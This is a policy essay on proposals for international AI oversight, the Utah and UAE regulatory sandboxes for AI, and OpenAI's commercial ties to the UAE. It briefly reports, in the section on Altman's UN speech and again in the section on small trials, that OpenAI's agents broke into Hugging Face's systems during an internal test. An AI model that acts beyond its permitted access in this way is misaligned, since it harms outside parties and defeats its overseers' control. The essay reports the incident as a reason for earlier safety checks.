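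On 9 September, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national safety rules and for compatible international approaches, including on when AI development "should slow or stop". Twelve days later, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI asked the United States to lead an effort to write global standards for measuring progress, human oversight and incident reporting. The standards would not be "licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*), and each government would decide whether to make them law.

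The two documents are compatible, since a government could turn a voluntary standard into a binding rule. But at the international level, the second rules out the kind of pre-deployment check that Altman raised in Dubai.

Altman's proposals sounded more like the IAEA when he addressed the UN Security Council on 23 September. According to *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wanted common standards so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also said that companies should not train a model unless they can make a strong case that it will stay under human control. This is stricter than what he said in Dubai, because training comes before deployment.

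Two months before the speech, during an internal test, OpenAI's own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A review just before public release would have come too late to prevent that, which was a good reason to move the check earlier.

Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November, proposing in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A company would have to show that its safety measures were good enough before it passed each limit, and the limits could rise as those measures improved.

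They suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared standard. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones, so a lower number is better. Unlike a count of operations, perplexity would reflect progress from better methods. But Kaplan points out that it covers only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more dangerous.

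The essay gives no first limit, names no one to check compliance and sets no penalty, as Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The IAEA has significant quantities for the first, inspectors for the second and a board for the third. So between 2023 and 2026 Altman moved the check to an earlier point in a model's development but became much vaguer about who would carry it out.

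Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, mocked the essay because Altman runs one of the companies he wants to restrain. Altman and Brockman answer that a careful company falls behind competitors if it stops alone. They say OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". That is a reasonable argument for common rules, but the same pressure gives companies a motive to cheat, which makes the lack of an inspector more important.

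### What governments have said

The day before Altman's Security Council speech, President Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). He said the country was leading China "by a lot" and that he would not stifle growth. Trump's position removes the main support for Altman's 2023 argument about chips, which assumed that the United States would want such a system. It leaves more room for technical standards that each government can adopt or ignore, which may be part of the reason OpenAI proposed them that week.

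In July 2025, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai, but presented it as a forum for cooperation rather than an inspection agency.

On 23 November 2026, Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to hold governments to that deadline.

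## The UAE as a place to test AI rules

An international agency would need a treaty between rivals, but a regulatory sandbox needs only one willing government. Schemes differ in detail, though most follow the same steps:

1. A company applies, describing its product, the rule that stands in its way and the risks.
2. The regulator lifts or softens that rule for this company alone, and limits how long the trial lasts, who may take part and what the product may do.
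3. The regulator supervises the trial and can stop it.
4. The company reports its results, and the regulator checks them.
5. The government changes the rule for everyone, gives the company an ordinary licence, or lets the exemption end.

Altman's case for a sandbox rests on the last step, because he wanted governments to watch people use AI before writing the rules.

### AI prescriptions in Utah

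The US state of Utah publishes its sandbox agreements, so outsiders can follow a trial. In October 2026 Nolla Health, a New York company, began a pilot there in which AI writes new prescriptions for acne. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, independent clinicians and a working group of the state's medical board review each proposal, and most applicants have to revise theirs several times.

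Nolla's AI may treat only adults whose acne is not severe, and may choose only from approved treatments that patients apply to the skin. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's timetable:

| Stage | Patients | Minimum length | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|---|
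| 1 | First 100 | 4 weeks | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | 8 weeks | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | None given | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third, but the state's description matches the company's instead.

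To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. A bad system would fail these targets, but one that rarely causes serious harm could easily meet them. If the AI seriously harmed one patient in a thousand, the chance of seeing no such case among 500 patients would be 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 61%. That matters little for acne cream but would matter a great deal for heart drugs.

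The pilot ends on 5 October 2027 unless the state extends it. The signed contract, the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars Nolla from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI causes. But the state can waive only its own rules. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval.

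Utah has already adjusted an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. At first, Doctronic could qualify for lighter supervision after 250 renewals in total, but the state now requires 250 in each group of drugs. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after launch the state knew of no serious safety incidents but had no robust evidence of benefits.

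Utah is now drafting a permanent rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a 24 November proposal that would let AI act without a clinician's prior review only inside the sandbox. Checking a sample, or checking after the patient has the prescription, would not count as review. Nolla's system would therefore have to stay in the sandbox from its second stage onwards.

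This is roughly the sequence Altman recommended, except that the draft appeared seven weeks after Nolla's pilot began. Given the minimum stage lengths, the pilot could not have finished its second stage by then, so its results can have had little influence on the draft.

### How RegLab works

RegLab, the UAE's own scheme, rests on a broader legal power. The UAE government's *Federal Decree Law No. (25) of 2018* (2018) lets the Cabinet grant a temporary licence to a project that uses AI or other new technology if no existing law regulates it. The Cabinet may also exempt the project from any federal law that obstructs it. The licence must serve to prepare legislation, so the scheme includes Altman's last step.

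The UAE Cabinet's *Cabinet Resolution No. (14) of 2019* (2019) sets out the procedure. An applicant submits a study of the project's effects, including social and economic ones, a list of risks and a plan for managing them. RegLab assesses the application and sends the Cabinet a recommendation that lists the laws to set aside and the views of the government bodies concerned. If the Cabinet agrees, RegLab decides how long the trial lasts and what the company must do. The company alone is liable for harm to others.

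The UAE's Cabinet can waive national law itself, so the UAE would not face Utah's problem with federal law. But the resolution sets no maximum length for a trial and does not require RegLab to publish its licences or results. Utah limits a first trial to 12 months, with up to two extensions of a year each, and its AI office reports to the legislature every year. Publication is especially important for a country that wants to test rules on the world's behalf, because other governments need to see the results to learn from them.

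RegLab has mostly dealt with things that a regulator can observe and isolate. In meetings in 2024, its committee reviewed projects including self-driving vehicles, an electric cargo plane and fractional bonds, which let people buy a small part of a bond, according to UAE Legislation's *The UAE Regulations Lab Committee Discusses Various Aspects of Legislation* (2024). None of the projects named there was a general-purpose AI model.

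### Better rules or better-funded firms?

The best-studied sandbox belongs to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which pioneered the idea in 2015 for companies with new financial products. More than 50 countries have since set up their own. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) uses firms' staggered entry into the British scheme to compare their funding before and after joining with that of similar firms outside it. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital, and their probability of raising any rose by 50%. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

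The working-paper version, *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (2020), found that small and young firms gained most, which would make sense if entry reassured investors who knew little about them. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, probably because they needed the regulator's advice less. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, also studied firms outside the sandbox and found some benefits for them too.

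These are good results for a government that wants more start-ups, but they are not evidence for Altman's argument, because neither study measures whether the regulator wrote better rules afterwards. Researchers could test that by comparing rules that followed a trial with similar rules that did not, looking at how often governments had to correct them or how much harm they failed to prevent. The funding result is also uncertain, because regulators choose which firms to admit and may pick ones that would have done well anyway.

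### What a small trial would miss

A regulator can keep a driverless car on certain roads, but a general-purpose model is much harder to contain. Nolla's app can offer a patient only one of a few acne treatments or none, but a chatbot's user can ask about medicine, a divorce and an election in the same conversation. The regulator would have to consider the rules for all those fields. An AI agent can also reach computers outside the trial, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

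A sandbox is especially poorly suited to testing for the subtle harms Altman warned about, because they would probably build up over years and across a great many users. A sandbox limits both the time and the number of users, which makes it safer but also makes these harms less likely to appear. Many participants would also already be using ChatGPT at home, which would blur any comparison with people outside the trial.

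Results from the UAE may also be of little use to other countries. The country has roughly 11 million people, most of them foreign nationals. A trial there could show whether an AI tutor makes mistakes in algebra, because algebra is the same everywhere. It would not show much about how AI affects a national election, since voters in the UAE do not choose the government. Foreign workers whose right to stay depends on their job might also hesitate to complain about a product that the state supports.

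### The UAE as host

Two days after the session, Al Olama told Bloomberg that becoming a testing ground was "something we are going to push for". He said that 120,000 people in the UAE worked in AI and related industries, up from 30,000 two years earlier. He called the country a "very strong partner" of the United States but would not rule out working with Chinese companies.

AP was more sceptical. Its report, which Newsday (2024) also carried, pointed out that the UAE's tight control of speech restricts the accurate information that programs like ChatGPT depend on. These controls are also a problem for a sandbox, which can only work if users, journalists and researchers are free to say what went wrong.

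AP also reported on G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company overseen by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. G42 has faced spying allegations over its ties to a phone app that experts identified as spyware. It has also faced claims that it could have secretly gathered Americans' genetic material for the Chinese government. Altman and Al Olama did not discuss any of this on stage.

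Altman had commercial reasons to praise the UAE. Newman noted that Altman was courting Middle Eastern investors for a chip venture and that G42 was already a partner of OpenAI. The Circuit mentioned reports that he was seeking money from the UAE itself. This doesn't prove that he praised the country to raise funds, but there was a conflict of interest. If OpenAI tested a product in the UAE, the government supervising the trial could also be an investor, and one of its most senior officials would control OpenAI's local partner.

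There is still a reasonable case for testing AI rules in the UAE. RegLab had existed for five years when Altman spoke, and the Cabinet can set aside a federal law without waiting for a parliament. The government also has the money to build what it wants to test. These are considerable advantages for a narrow product with measurable results, such as a delivery robot, and a foreign regulator could check the findings if the UAE published the data. Speed is less attractive in trials involving surveillance or political speech, where a slow public argument might protect people.

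### What came of it

Dubai took up the idea within months. Dubai Future Foundation's *AI Retreat* says the Dubai Sandbox, a new scheme run by the emirate rather than the federal government, "builds upon the statement of Sam Altman". The state news agency's report, carried by Bawaba AI, credits Altman with stressing that Dubai could be an open laboratory for technology companies worldwide, but it was Al Olama who expressed that ambition on stage.

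The Dubai Sandbox began with trials for gig work and property technology, which the foundation opened in October 2024, according to Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Future Foundation launches Gig Economy and PropTech Sandboxes*. The foundation explicitly invited AI companies in March 2025, when it signed an agreement with an AI centre in Hamburg to bring European firms to Dubai for testing, as Dubai Media Office's *Sandbox Dubai strikes first global partnership in MoU with AI Center Hamburg* reports. A call for projects using health data followed that November. MENA Startup Digest's *Sandbox Dubai Report Outlines The Future Of Regulatory Innovation* still lists AI among the areas where uses are "in development".

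It is unclear whether the one-day conference Al Olama promised ever took place. The AI Retreat, held in Dubai in 2024, was a different kind of event. Altman had wanted world leaders to discuss oversight of the most powerful systems, but at the retreat OpenAI's head of Middle East policy joined a panel with people from the technology companies Palantir and InstaDeep on how governments could speed up the adoption of AI.

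OpenAI's business with the UAE grew much faster. In May 2025 OpenAI, G42 and several American and Japanese companies announced Stargate UAE, a data centre in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. G42 would build it, OpenAI and the software company Oracle would operate it, and the partners aimed to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided it met American security and reporting requirements.
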